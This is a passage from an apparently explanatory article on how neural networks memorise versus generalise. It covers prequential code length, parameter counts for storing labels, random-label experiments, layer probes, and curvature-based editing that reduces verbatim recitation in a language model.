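Suppose that Alice has a labelled training set and Bob has only the inputs. Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. They agree in advance on a network, its starting weights and a training procedure. Alice sends the first label in full, and both of them train a copy of the network on it. The network then gives a probability to each possible label of the second input. If the correct label has probability p, Alice can send it in −log₂ p bits. Both retrain on the two examples they now share, and they continue in this way to the end of the list. The total is the sequential code length, which researchers usually call the prequential code length:

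L = sum over i of −log₂ p(label i | input i and the first i − 1 examples)

Bob receives no weights, but he ends up with the same trained network as Alice because he repeats her training. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, calculate that sending a million weights at 32 bits each would take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as a plain list of CIFAR-10's labels. Retraining after every example would take too long, so researchers retrain after blocks of examples.

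With random labels, the earlier examples give no information about the next label. The network can do no better than give each of the K possible labels the same probability, so each label adds log₂ K bits and the code length for n labels is n · log₂ K. Blier and Ollivier use a counting argument like the one for lookup tables to prove that no other code does much better. The chance that any program saves more than 21 bits on a random list is less than one in a million, however long the list.

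On the clock with 113 hours, each random label takes 6.82 bits. For the true answers, suppose a network guesses until it has 2,000 examples, then learns the rule and gives each later correct answer a probability of 0.999. Each later label then takes 0.0014 bits.

| Examples | Random labels | True answers, rule found after 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,800 bits | 6,800 bits |
| 2,000 | 13,600 bits | 13,600 bits |
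| 6,000 | 40,900 bits | 13,600 bits |
| 12,000 | 81,800 bits | 13,700 bits |

The 13,600 bits measure how many labels the network has to receive before it can predict the rest. The rule itself is much shorter. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a single label can eliminate most of the candidate rules. On the 67-hour clock, one label can cut the number of candidates to a sixty-seventh, so an ideal learner could pick out one of the 2⁶⁴⁰ settings of Pearce and colleagues' 640-bit network after about 105 labels. Real networks need many more labels. Varma and colleagues' networks often struggled to find the rule for the 113-hour clock when trained on 1,500 to 2,000 pairs. The code length therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the task.

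Real pictures fall between the two columns of the table. Blier and Ollivier encoded MNIST's 60,000 labels in 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 for a plain list, using a network that reached 99.5% test accuracy. CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels took 45,300 bits, or 0.91 per label, compared with 166,000 for a plain list. After about 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each new label took fewer bits than in a plain list, but the total was smaller only after 5,000, because a large network trained on very few pictures can give high probability to wrong labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) relates the code length to the area under a learning curve, so a network that predicts well from few examples has a short code.

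Blier and Ollivier also trained a network on MNIST with a method that minimises the bits in the weights plus the bits still needed for the labels. With true labels, the total was fewer bits than a plain list of the labels, and about half of it was in the weights. With random labels, the network's predictions ended up no better than chance, and its weights held no information about the labels. Storing a random label in the weights saves nothing, because it takes as many bits there as in the list. Ordinary training doesn't penalise bits stored in the weights, and the same kind of network could fit the random labels when trained that way.

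### Separating stored bits from learned ones

The code length counts everything the network had to receive, including details it may never use again. Researchers correct for this by subtracting the number of bits the final network would still need, and the result depends on whether they measure that on old or new examples. With losses in bits:

regret = L − n · (final training loss)

excess description length = L − n · (final test loss)

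*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the regret, while Donoway and colleagues use the excess description length. If a network memorises 6,000 random labels on the 113-hour clock, its training loss is close to zero and the regret is about 40,900 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly on new inputs, its test loss is 6.82 bits and the excess description length is zero. The network has therefore stored about 40,900 bits without learning anything general. If a network has found the rule, both losses are close to zero and both measures are about 13,600 bits.

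The two measures differ by n times the gap between test loss and training loss, much as Feldman's memorisation scores add up to n times the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy.

The excess description length for random labels is zero only in an idealised case. Attri and Guth found that networks trained on random labels become confident about new pictures while their accuracy stays near chance. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 1%, encoding the label takes 6.64 bits, compared with 3.32 bits if all ten classes are treated as equally likely. The network's test loss can therefore exceed that of guessing, which makes the excess description length negative. Donoway and colleagues accept negative values and interpret them as a sign that training has made the network worse at predicting new examples.

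Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both terms in a subtraction like the one that gives the regret are only upper bounds on the true number of bits, so the difference need not be an upper bound itself. However, Yang and colleagues prove that when networks fit their training set almost perfectly, the regret is on average an upper bound on the length of a description of the trained weights, in a code that accounts for how the weights vary with the labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between the regret and the error on new pictures was above 0.9. This supports the link between stored bits and poor generalisation, although a correlation alone can't show which causes the other.

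### How many parameters it takes to store n labels

A network has to hold these bits in its weights, and Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, trace research on how many labels a network can fit back to the 1960s. The best-known early result, published by Thomas Cover in 1965, concerns a single unit with d weights that answers "yes" if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive and "no" otherwise. Given n points with no special alignment, the number of ways of labelling them that the unit can fit is

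2 · [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When n = 2d, the brackets contain exactly half of the terms that add up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the unit can fit half of all 2ⁿ labellings. This is why the unit's capacity is usually put at two labels per weight. The limit becomes sharp for large d. A unit with 100 weights can fit 150 random labels almost every time, but can fit 250 in fewer than one case in 1,000.

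For larger networks, theorists have looked for constructions that fit every possible labelling. Zhang and colleagues' network, with one hidden unit per example, needs only 2n + d parameters because all the units share the same input weights. It would have (d + 2)n if each connection counted separately. Yun and colleagues add another hidden layer, which reduces the number of units from n to about 4√n. Each layer is 2√n units wide, and each example switches on its own combination of units. The connections between the layers number 2√n × 2√n = 4n, and the complete network has about

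4n + (2d + 6)√n

connections. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 cropped pictures, this comes to about 1.25 million, compared with 118 million separate connections in Zhang and colleagues' network. Yun and colleagues also show that a network with three hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units could memorise a million pictures in 1,000 classes. The number of units grows only as √n, but the number of weights still grows in proportion to n.

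Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of weights to about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network is only 12 units wide but very deep. It places the inputs at well-separated points along a line, then divides them into groups and packs each group's labels into one long number.

Suppose 16 inputs are split into four groups of four, with the labels 1011, 0010, 1110 and 0101. Read as binary numbers, these are 11, 2, 14 and 5, so four weights can hold all 16 labels. For a new query, the network finds the right group and retrieves its number. A second packed number holds the positions of the group's inputs. The later layers unpack both numbers piece by piece until they reach the position that matches the query, and the network outputs the label stored there.

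With n binary labels, there are roughly √n groups of √n labels, so each of the roughly √n weights has to be about √n bits long. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with so few weights needs weights of about this length. The counting argument for lookup tables also applies to W weights of B bits each, so WB must be at least n if the wiring is fixed. Letting the wiring vary adds only a term proportional to W log W to the bit count WB.

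The saving in weights therefore disappears once their precision is limited. With fixed wiring and 32-bit weights, a million binary labels need at least 31,250 weights, and ten million need ten times as many. Morris and colleagues found that trained networks store fewer than four bits per weight, far below the 32 bits this limit assumes. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training could find a network with far fewer weights than examples. Their theorem also requires a minimum distance between inputs. Without it, they note, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to n.

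Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, combine a rule and stored labels in one formula. They consider inputs and labels made of 0s and 1s, and assume that a small network generates the labels before noise flips a share ε of them. A second network whose weights are each 0 or 1 can then fit the whole training set with at most

W_rule + n · H(ε) + smaller terms

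weights, where W_rule is the number of weights in the small network and H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). One part of the network copies the rule, another stores which labels the noise has flipped, and the last layers reverse the rule's answer wherever there was a flip.

If ε is 0, H(ε) is 0 and the rule is enough for any number of examples. If ε is one half, the labels are random, H(ε) is 1 and the network needs about one weight per label, as a lookup table would. With 5% of the labels flipped, H(ε) is 0.286, so storing the exceptions takes about 14,300 weights for 50,000 examples and 286,000 for a million. The smaller terms grow roughly as n to the power of ¾, so they become small relative to the main term only when n is very large.

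Storing the exceptions also raises the error on new examples, but not by much. Harel and colleagues prove that, for large training sets, the smallest network that fits every training example has an error of about 2ε(1 − ε) on new examples with the same kind of noise. With 5% noise this is 9.5%, compared with 5% for the rule alone. The formula describes a hand-designed network, and a trained network may not divide its weights so neatly between the rule and the exceptions.

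### Width and training time in small image classifiers

Attri and Guth measured how much width and training time a network needs as the training set grows. They trained small convolutional networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using true labels, random labels, or images made of random pixels. Each network had three convolutional layers, and the widest had 128 times as many channels per layer as the narrowest. Training stopped when a network had fitted every example or after 100 epochs.

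The width needed to fit all the examples grew roughly as a power of n. The exponent was about 0.4 for random labels on real pictures, so 16 times as many pictures required a network about three times as wide. It was between 0.2 and 0.4 for true labels, and between 0.5 and 0.7 for random pixels.

A lookup table with a fixed number of bits per weight would need weights in proportion to n. Most weights connect one layer to the next, so their number grows with the square of the width, and the width would need to grow as n to the power 0.5. Random labels were slightly easier to fit than this exponent implies, and random pixels were as hard or harder. The exponent for true labels was above zero, probably because the networks also had to store pictures that didn't fit the patterns they had learned. The 100-epoch limit makes the results harder to interpret, because some narrow networks may have had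 enough capacity to store the labels but not enough training time to fit them.

Attri and Guth then measured training time in networks of one width, with 128, 256 and 512 channels in the three layers. They expected the number of epochs needed to fit random labels to stay constant if the network stored each example separately, or to rise if the examples competed for space. It fell instead. The number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy closely followed

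t₉₅ = a + b/n

With the same batch size and learning rate for every training set, a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The value of b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. The table uses b = 75,000 to calculate the number of epochs and the total number of pictures the network sees, counting repeats.

| Training data | Epochs, 3,125 pictures | Epochs, 50,000 pictures | Total views, 3,125 pictures | Total views, 50,000 pictures |
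|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 34 | 12 | 107,000 | 590,000 |
| Random labels | 59 | 36 | 183,000 | 1,810,000 |
| Random pixels | 53 | 31 | 167,000 | 1,545,000 |

With 16 times as many pictures, the network needs fewer passes over each one, but the total amount of training still rises, almost tenfold for random labels. Bonnaire and colleagues found a similar increase in diffusion models, which went through more updates before they began memorising when they were trained on more photographs.

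Multiplying the formula by n gives a total of an + b views. Each additional picture adds 34.7 views if its label is random and 10.3 if the label is true. Even pictures with true labels need repeated views, perhaps because such small networks can't reach 95% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 without storing some exceptions.

The constant b behaves like a fixed amount of initial training that the network needs once, whatever the size of the training set. It corresponds to about 700 updates of 108 pictures each. If all the examples share this initial training, that would explain why the number of epochs falls as n grows, even if storing one example never makes another easier to store. It would also explain why b is nearly the same for all three kinds of data.

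A second set of runs is broadly compatible with this explanation. Attri and Guth increased the batch size and the learning rate in proportion to the training set, which kept the number of updates per epoch roughly constant. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates per epoch was then the same as in the first set, so a start-up phase should have taken about the same number of epochs. For true and random labels, the number of epochs again fell with n and was only slightly higher than in the first set. With random pixels, however, the networks failed to fit all the images within 100 epochs when there were 12,500 or more. Attri and Guth do not identify a mechanism, but suggest examining whether updates for different examples point in similar directions.

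In other experiments, memorising took more epochs as the training set grew. In Song and Ye's transformers, this happened as the labels took up more of the network's capacity. The networks in Attri and Guth's timing experiment had millions of weights for at most 166,000 bits of labels, so they had plenty of spare capacity. This difference could reconcile the two results, but it doesn't explain why Arpit and colleagues' large plain networks took many more epochs to fit larger sets of random pixels. Attri and Guth's failures with random pixels suggest that the batch size and learning rate may matter.

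The study is also small, with only five training-set sizes and a single run for each combination of settings. The reported experiments took about 15 hours in total on one graphics processor. The training curves for random pixels were irregular. Attri and Guth present their formula as a compact description of these runs and warn against using it to predict training times for larger datasets.

### What memorising networks answer on new pictures

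Unlike a bare lookup table, a network always gives an answer for a new input. Attri and Guth tested whether networks that have memorised the same random labels also give the same answers elsewhere. They trained 20 networks on each kind of data, varying only the starting weights, and measured the disagreement between them as

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(single prediction)

where H is the uncertainty of a prediction. If one network is certain that a picture shows a dog and another is certain that it shows a ship, neither has any uncertainty, but their average prediction is an even split with an uncertainty of 1 bit. The disagreement is then 1 bit. It is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities, even if they are all unsure.

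Networks trained on true labels largely agreed on new pictures. When the labels were random, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures, but disagreed more and more on new ones as they became more confident. They therefore had no common way of extending the stored labels to new pictures. If they had all given each new picture the label of the most similar training picture, using the same measure of similarity, they would have agreed on the new pictures too.

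Networks trained on random pixels disagreed about as much as if each had picked a class at random with the same confidence. Those trained on random labels disagreed somewhat less. The structure of real photographs may therefore have slightly influenced all the random-label networks, although it did not help them answer correctly.

### When there is always more to learn

Even a single rule can become slightly more expensive as the training set grows, if it has parameters that the learner must estimate from noisy data. Blier and Ollivier cite a standard result for a model with d parameters:

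L = n · h + (d/2) · log₂ n + a constant

where h is the unavoidable cost of each label. More examples allow the learner to estimate each parameter more precisely, with a typical error proportional to 1/√n, and writing a number down to that precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits. Doubling the training set therefore adds half a bit per parameter. For a rule with 20 parameters, this is 10 bits, while doubling a list of 6,000 random labels on the 113-hour clock adds 40,900. The result relies on assumptions that neural networks usually don't meet, but it shows how small the extra cost of a fixed rule can be.

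Photographs and text probably don't follow one fixed rule. They contain many patterns, some of which apply to very few inputs. In one of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, a pattern that applies to a share π of the inputs and saves Δ bits each time lowers the average loss by only πΔ. But the saving over the whole training set is nπΔ bits, which grows with n. If describing the pattern takes c bits, learning it shortens the total description when

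n > c / (πΔ)

Suppose a pattern takes 200 bits to describe, applies to one input in 1,000 and saves 1 bit each time. It is worth learning only if the training set has more than 200,000 examples.

More patterns pass this test as the training set grows. Suppose that each pattern takes 200 bits and saves 1 bit each time it applies, and that the i-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/i². About 55 patterns are then worth learning with a million examples, and about 550 with 100 million. In this case, the number of bits worth learning grows as √n, which is slower than the growth of a lookup table's size but has no limit.

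Finzi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from how a model's loss falls with more data. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset, and estimate it as the area between the loss curve and the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same area to estimate the description length of a trained model. The area is small for random data, because the loss on new examples never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls quickly and then levels off.

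For many kinds of data, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of training data, D, follows a scaling law of the form (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ and β are constants for the dataset. The area under this curve from 0 to D is D₀^β · D^(1−β)/(1 − β). Subtracting the rectangle below the final loss, which has an area of D₀^β · D^(1−β), leaves

learned structure = [β/(1 − β)] · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

Finzi and colleagues get the same result for a learner with unlimited computing power. If β is between 0 and 1, the amount of learned structure keeps growing with D, but more slowly than D. The table compares the growth in bits for the three cases, using β = 0.3 as an example.

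| Data | 10 times the data | 1,000 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 10 times the bits | 1,000 times the bits |
| Data with a scaling law, β = 0.3 | 5 times | 126 times |
| A fixed rule that the network has already found | almost no change | almost no change |

The toy example with frequencies of 1/i² agrees with this formula. The patterns that aren't yet worth learning leave a loss proportional to 1/√n, so β is 0.5 and the formula correctly predicts that the learned structure grows as √n. Finzi and colleagues also cite work by Marcus Hutter showing that certain assumptions about the data are enough to produce such power laws.

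The area under the loss curve is a rough estimate of learned structure. It was typically several times larger than the result of a more rigorous method that Finzi and colleagues also tried, although the two methods ranked datasets in much the same order. Learned structure was a tiny share of the total information in the datasets they measured. In a large collection of small images, more than 99% of the information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. A network can therefore keep learning more from such data while storing almost none of it.

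The amount to be learned can also depend on whether the learner has enough computing power to use a short rule. Finzi and colleagues showed this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step by a simple fixed rule. They trained transformers to predict the row several steps later. A model that could work through the intermediate steps needed only the simple rule, but a model that had to predict the final row directly had to learn many recurring shapes and what happens when they collide. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and the estimated amount of structure it learned rose as its computing power increased. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the amount dropped sharply, probably because the model had found the simple rule. Finzi and colleagues accept that natural data might also have a much shorter description,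 but they expect that using it would take far more computation than anyone could perform.

Finding all the patterns takes data as well as bits. In another of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, a task involves many equally common concepts, and the network needs an example of each. With 1,000 concepts, it takes about 700 examples on average to cover the first 500, but nearly 7,500 to cover them all. The last missing concept alone takes about 1,000. If some concepts are rarer than others, covering them all takes even more examples.

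The size of the training set also affects which labels a network has to store. If the training set were 100 times as large, one of Feldman's kinds of bird picture that had appeared only once would appear about 100 times, and the network could learn what those pictures have in common. The larger set would also contain new kinds that appear only once, so the network would still have exceptions to store.

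## Are memorising and generalising separate inside a network?

A network that learns from photographs or text has to learn patterns that many examples share and also store some exceptions. In the theory of competing circuits, two mechanisms with separate weights do these two jobs. A network could also keep them apart by using different layers, or the same weights in different combinations. Or there may be only one mechanism, in which case "memorising" and "generalising" just describe how well it does on different inputs.

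### A network made of lookup tables

Chatterjee's *Learning and Memorization* (2018) makes the best case for a single mechanism. He built networks entirely out of lookup tables, and they still did well on new inputs. The inputs are black or white pixels, and the answer is yes or no. Each table reads k values and has a row for each of their 2ᵏ combinations. During training, the table counts how often each row occurs with each answer, then stores the more common answer. A coin toss sets the answer for any row with a tie or no examples. Tables in the first layer read randomly chosen pixels, and those in later layers read the outputs of randomly chosen tables in the layer before. Training fills in one layer at a time, using the final answer as the target for every table.

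A network for four-pixel pictures shows how this can generalise. Suppose the training pictures 1111 and 1010 have the answer "yes", and 0000 and 0101 have the answer "no". A single table would need 16 rows, and training would fill only four of them. The network instead uses one small table for the first two pixels, another for the last two, and a third that takes their outputs as its input. Both small tables learn to output "yes" for 11 and 10 and "no" for 00 and 01. The third learns to output "yes" when both of its inputs are "yes" and "no" when both are "no". For the new picture 1110, both small tables output "yes", so the network does too. The four examples fill ten of the network's 12 rows and determine its answer for eight of the 16 possible pictures.

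The generalisation comes from splitting the input into small pieces. A new picture is almost never in the training set as a whole, but most of its pieces are, and each row pools all the training pictures that share a piece. The answer is right only if a piece goes with the same label in new pictures as in the training pictures, which depends on the data. Chatterjee leaves open why this works as well as it does. A standard bound on the gap between training and test accuracy is 0.34 for k = 2 and doubles each time k rises by 2, so from k = 6 it exceeds 1, the largest possible gap.

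He tested the method on MNIST by separating the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using five layers of 1,024 tables and one output table.

| Inputs per table (k) | Rows per table | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81% | 81% | 53% |
| 8 | 256 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
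| 16 | 65,536 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

The tables' best test accuracy was 90%, compared with 87% for logistic regression (a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the pixels) and 98% for a convolutional network. On a similar two-way split of CIFAR-10, the tables and nearest-neighbour methods both scored 63%, compared with 71% for a convolutional network and 50% for guessing.

The gap between training and test accuracy estimates the average of Feldman's memorisation scores. It grows from zero at k = 4, where each row pools an average of 3,750 of the 60,000 training pictures, to 0.34 at k = 16, where there are more rows than pictures. The same construction can therefore memorise hardly at all or a great deal, and no second mechanism takes over at any point.

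Random labels were also harder than true ones to fit with the lookup tables, which needed k = 12 to fit random labels about as well as they fitted true labels with k = 4. Arpit and colleagues had seen a similar difference in neural networks and took it as a sign that networks do not simply memorise real data. Chatterjee replies that this difference alone can't rule out memorising, because it also appears in lookup tables, which only memorise.

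Chatterjee's networks show that storing answers and generalising don't need different kinds of parts. This holds even if one objects that his small tables don't really memorise, because a row that keeps only the majority answer for thousands of pictures has not stored the answer to any one of them. On this view, he has built a rule out of parts that resemble lookup tables. His networks don't show that ordinary networks work this way, because gradual training can give inner layers useful intermediate tasks, while his tables are all trained to predict the final answer directly.

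### Random labels in the last layers

Ordinary networks can divide memorising and generalising between layers. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks on pictures with random labels while constantly altering the pictures, a common technique called data augmentation. They cropped and flipped the pictures, changed their colours, and blended pairs of pictures together with their labels. Each original picture kept the same random label throughout. Each network had a convolutional part, usually ResNet18, followed by a small plain network.

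After training, they tested the output of the convolutional part with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's inner activity as input. For each new picture, the probe found the 20 training pictures with the most similar outputs and predicted the class from their true labels. The probe therefore measures whether the network places pictures of the same class close together. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

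| Training | Probe accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels, altered pictures | 76.2% |
| True labels | 83.6% |
| True labels, altered pictures | 91.3% |

All the trained networks fitted their training labels perfectly on the unaltered pictures. Training on random labels without altering the pictures destroyed most of the useful information that an untrained network passes on, except in the earliest layers, which kept most of it. When the pictures were altered during training, the network learned useful features even though the labels carried no information.

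Anagnostidis and colleagues then probed each layer with both the true and the random labels. Throughout the convolutional part, the probe predicted the random labels no better than chance. The network had fitted the random labels only in the plain layers at the end, where the probe predicted the random training labels well but its accuracy on the true labels dropped sharply.

The researchers attribute this to the number of altered pictures, which is too large for the network to store each one separately. When they gave every altered version its own random label, the network could not fit the labels within 980,000 updates once there were enough versions. When all versions of a picture shared a label, the probe's accuracy rose with the number of versions. The network can fit shared labels by learning features that cropping and colour changes don't affect, then storing one label per picture.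 Such features also tend to group pictures of the same kind of object, such as dogs.

This works only if the versions of a picture resemble one another. Anagnostidis and colleagues took 1,000 pictures and, instead of altering each one, used 50 other photographs of the same true class as its versions. The probe's accuracy was 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary alterations of 1,000 pictures, even though the photographs contain more information about the class than altered copies do.

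The division between layers therefore depends on how the network learns. The alterations also bring in some human knowledge, because people chose them knowing that a cropped or recoloured dog is still a dog. Stored answers are not confined to the last layers either. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation in the last layer of a transformer, some of it moved to earlier layers.

### True labels in networks trained on wrong ones

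In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) looked for useful information in networks trained on unaltered pictures with partly random labels. They redrew each label at random with a fixed probability. With ten classes, redrawing 80% of the labels makes 72% of all labels wrong, because one in ten redrawn labels is right by chance.

The main probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network. For each label, it collects a layer's outputs for all the training pictures with that label and finds the main directions in which these outputs vary. It then gives a new picture the label whose directions form the smallest angle with the layer's output for that picture. The table compares the networks' test accuracy with the probe's accuracy on its best layer. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

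| Network and data | Network, 40% redrawn | Probe, 40% redrawn | Network, 80% redrawn | Probe, 80% redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 73.3% | 96.5% | 32.1% | 83.4% |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 61.4% | 81.9% | 25.6% | 73.9% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 51.5% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 43.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.5% | 31.4% | 3.4% | 5.0% |

Ketha and Ramaswamy mostly report relative gains, which can make small differences look large. Their 45% improvement for AlexNet with 80% of labels redrawn is a rise from 3.4% to 5.0%. They also chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which slightly favours the probe.

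The label counts make it less surprising that a probe can do better than the network. With 80% of labels redrawn, 28% of each digit's pictures still have the right label, and only 8% have each of the wrong ones. A probe that pools thousands of pictures can pick up this difference, while a network that fits every training label also reproduces the wrong ones. Ketha and Ramaswamy consider the reasons for the probe's success largely unclear. Five other kinds of probe did about as well.

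The same probe was more accurate on an untrained network's layers than the trained network was in its own answers, except when few labels were wrong. Part of the gain must therefore come from the pictures and the probe, not from anything the network learned. Training usually improved the probe's results in at least one layer, but not for MNIST with 80% of labels redrawn. The rise from 32.1% to 83.4% in that case, one of the largest in the study, is therefore not evidence that the network had learned a rule that its answers didn't show.

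The researchers also built probes using the true labels. These did better on trained networks than on untrained ones in at least one layer of every network, which is stronger evidence that training on corrupted labels had added useful structure. In a plain network trained on MNIST with every label redrawn, a probe of this kind on the last hidden layer was 95% accurate, while the network's own answers were no better than chance. Training on random labels doesn't always leave this much information, and the figure for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was only 12.4%.

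Memorising and generalising were less neatly separated by layer in these networks than in those of Anagnostidis and colleagues. In many of these networks, a probe on a later layer predicted the labels of new pictures better than the network did and also reproduced nearly all the corrupted training labels. The outputs of one layer can therefore contain both the general patterns and enough detail to recover individual stored answers. A probe can't show which of this information the network uses.

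### Whether stored answers have intermediate steps

Another way to tell a stored answer from a computed one is to look for intermediate steps. The rule for clock arithmetic uses intermediate angles and products that a person can name. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues, in a 2023 series of posts on how language models recall facts, that a purely memorised answer has no such steps. The team had studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. It traced the lookup to about 50,000 neurons in five layers but could not fully explain how those neurons perform it.

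The team bases its argument on the definition of pure memorisation, a task where knowing some of the answers doesn't help with the others, except by showing which answers are common. If a feature shared by many athletes, such as a first name, helped to predict their sport, a network could use it to make better guesses about new athletes, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. So the useful intermediate values can only combine features of single examples. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other arbitrary numbers for everyone else. This neuron is itself a lookup table, and so is any sum of such neurons. The only complete explanation of what they compute is the list of athletes and sports.

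Any neuron can be written out as a table if its possible inputs are finite, even in a network that generalises. A neuron that detects vertical edges could be listed picture by picture, but "vertical edge" is a much shorter description. The difference between memorising and generalising therefore depends on whether a shorter description exists. Many tasks involve both. Most English nouns form their plural with "s", but a learner has to memorise "children". Matching athletes to their sports also involves both, because the last part of a name gives some clue to the sport.

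The argument rules out meaningful intermediate features, but not a method that people can understand. In 2026, another group of researchers tried to write by hand the weights of a lookup that stores random labels for pairs of symbols in a network with one layer of ReLU units. They assigned several units to each label and chose the input weights so that all of a label's units output zero for every pair with that label. Each active unit lowers the score of every label it is assigned to. The correct label therefore scores exactly zero, and a wrong label scores less than zero if at least one of its units is active.

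For example, suppose label A has units 1 and 2, label B has units 1 and 3, and label C has units 3 and 4, all with output weights of −1. For a pair with label B, units 1 and 3 output zero. If unit 2 outputs 0.5 and unit 4 outputs 2, the scores are −0.5 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C, so the network outputs B, the label with the highest score. No unit represents anything in particular, but the method is easy to follow.

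Networks written by hand with this method do not yet store as many pairs as trained networks, and how trained networks store so many remains unexplained. When 90% accuracy was required, the number of pairs stored grew almost in proportion to the number of weights in both kinds of network, but trained networks stored about ten times as many. When 100% accuracy was required, the hand-written networks fell further behind as they grew. When the researchers wrote only the input weights by hand and let training find the output weights, fully trained networks still stored about 3.5 times as many pairs.

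In the hand-written network, each unit is used for several labels, and each input weight affects every pair that contains a particular symbol. No weight is used for only one stored answer, so deleting weights to remove one answer would damage others. Likewise, if the stored answers and a rule share weights, deleting weights to remove one would damage the other.

### Shared weights and separate directions

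As evidence that real circuits share weights, Varma told Filan that much of the parameter norm comes from the same weights both while a network is memorising and after it has generalised. He said the overlap is far greater than chance would produce, but gave no figures in the interview. He thinks this is probably because some weights happen to start out larger than others and both circuits use them. The overlap doesn't prove that both circuits use a weight at once, because the weight could be large at both times and serve a different purpose at each.

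Two mechanisms can share every weight and still be separable. Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights, written here with a semicolon between the rows:

(3, 1; 1, 3) = (2, 2; 2, 2) + (1, −1; −1, 1)

The input (1, 1) produces the output (4, 4), which comes entirely from the part with the 2s. The input (1, −1) produces (2, −2), which comes entirely from the part with the 1s. Subtracting the part with the 1s would remove the response to (1, −1) and leave the response to (1, 1) unchanged, but setting any one of the four original weights to zero would change both responses. The two parts differ in direction, meaning the combination of inputs each responds to. Nanda and colleagues removed the rule for clock arithmetic in a similar way, by deleting five frequencies rather than particular weights.

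Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such directions in much larger transformers using the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research had found high curvature around single memorised examples, because a small change in the weights can spoil a stored answer. But each stored answer tends to depend on a different direction, so the directions that many examples share have higher curvature on average. For instance, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one example in 1,000 and zero for the rest has an average of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 examples has an average of 1.

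To estimate this average, the researchers recorded the inputs to a layer and the gradients at its output, which show how the loss would respond to changes there. They found the main directions vⱼ of the inputs and uᵢ of the gradients, with strengths μⱼ and λᵢ. Each pair of directions accounts for one component of the weight matrix W, with

size = uᵢᵀWvⱼ and curvature ≈ λᵢμⱼ

The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up a set share of the total, and deleted the rest. The calculation doesn't need a list of memorised examples, though they used one to decide which layers to edit.

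They first tested this on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with random labels for 10% of the pictures. The network initially gave the random label for 81.6% of these pictures and the true label for 10.5%. After the researchers edited the first and last of its 12 layers, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had therefore learned patterns that could classify most of the randomly labelled pictures correctly, but the memorised random labels had been overriding them.

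The second test used OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters and openly available training data. The researchers collected passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. Editing three layers reduced exact recitation of such passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which had to train on examples of memorised text, left it at 60.0%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

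The evidence for curvature itself is weaker in the language model. The researchers also tried a standard decomposition of the weight matrices that ignores the training data, and deleting its smallest components worked about as well. This reduced recitation to 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the vision transformer, where the standard decomposition restored only 58.9% of the true labels.

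The directions also did not divide cleanly into two groups. In one layer of the language model, low-curvature and high-curvature directions both responded to memorised and ordinary text, but to different degrees. The half with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised text, and the 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

Deleting the low-curvature components also affected other abilities.

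| Ability | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
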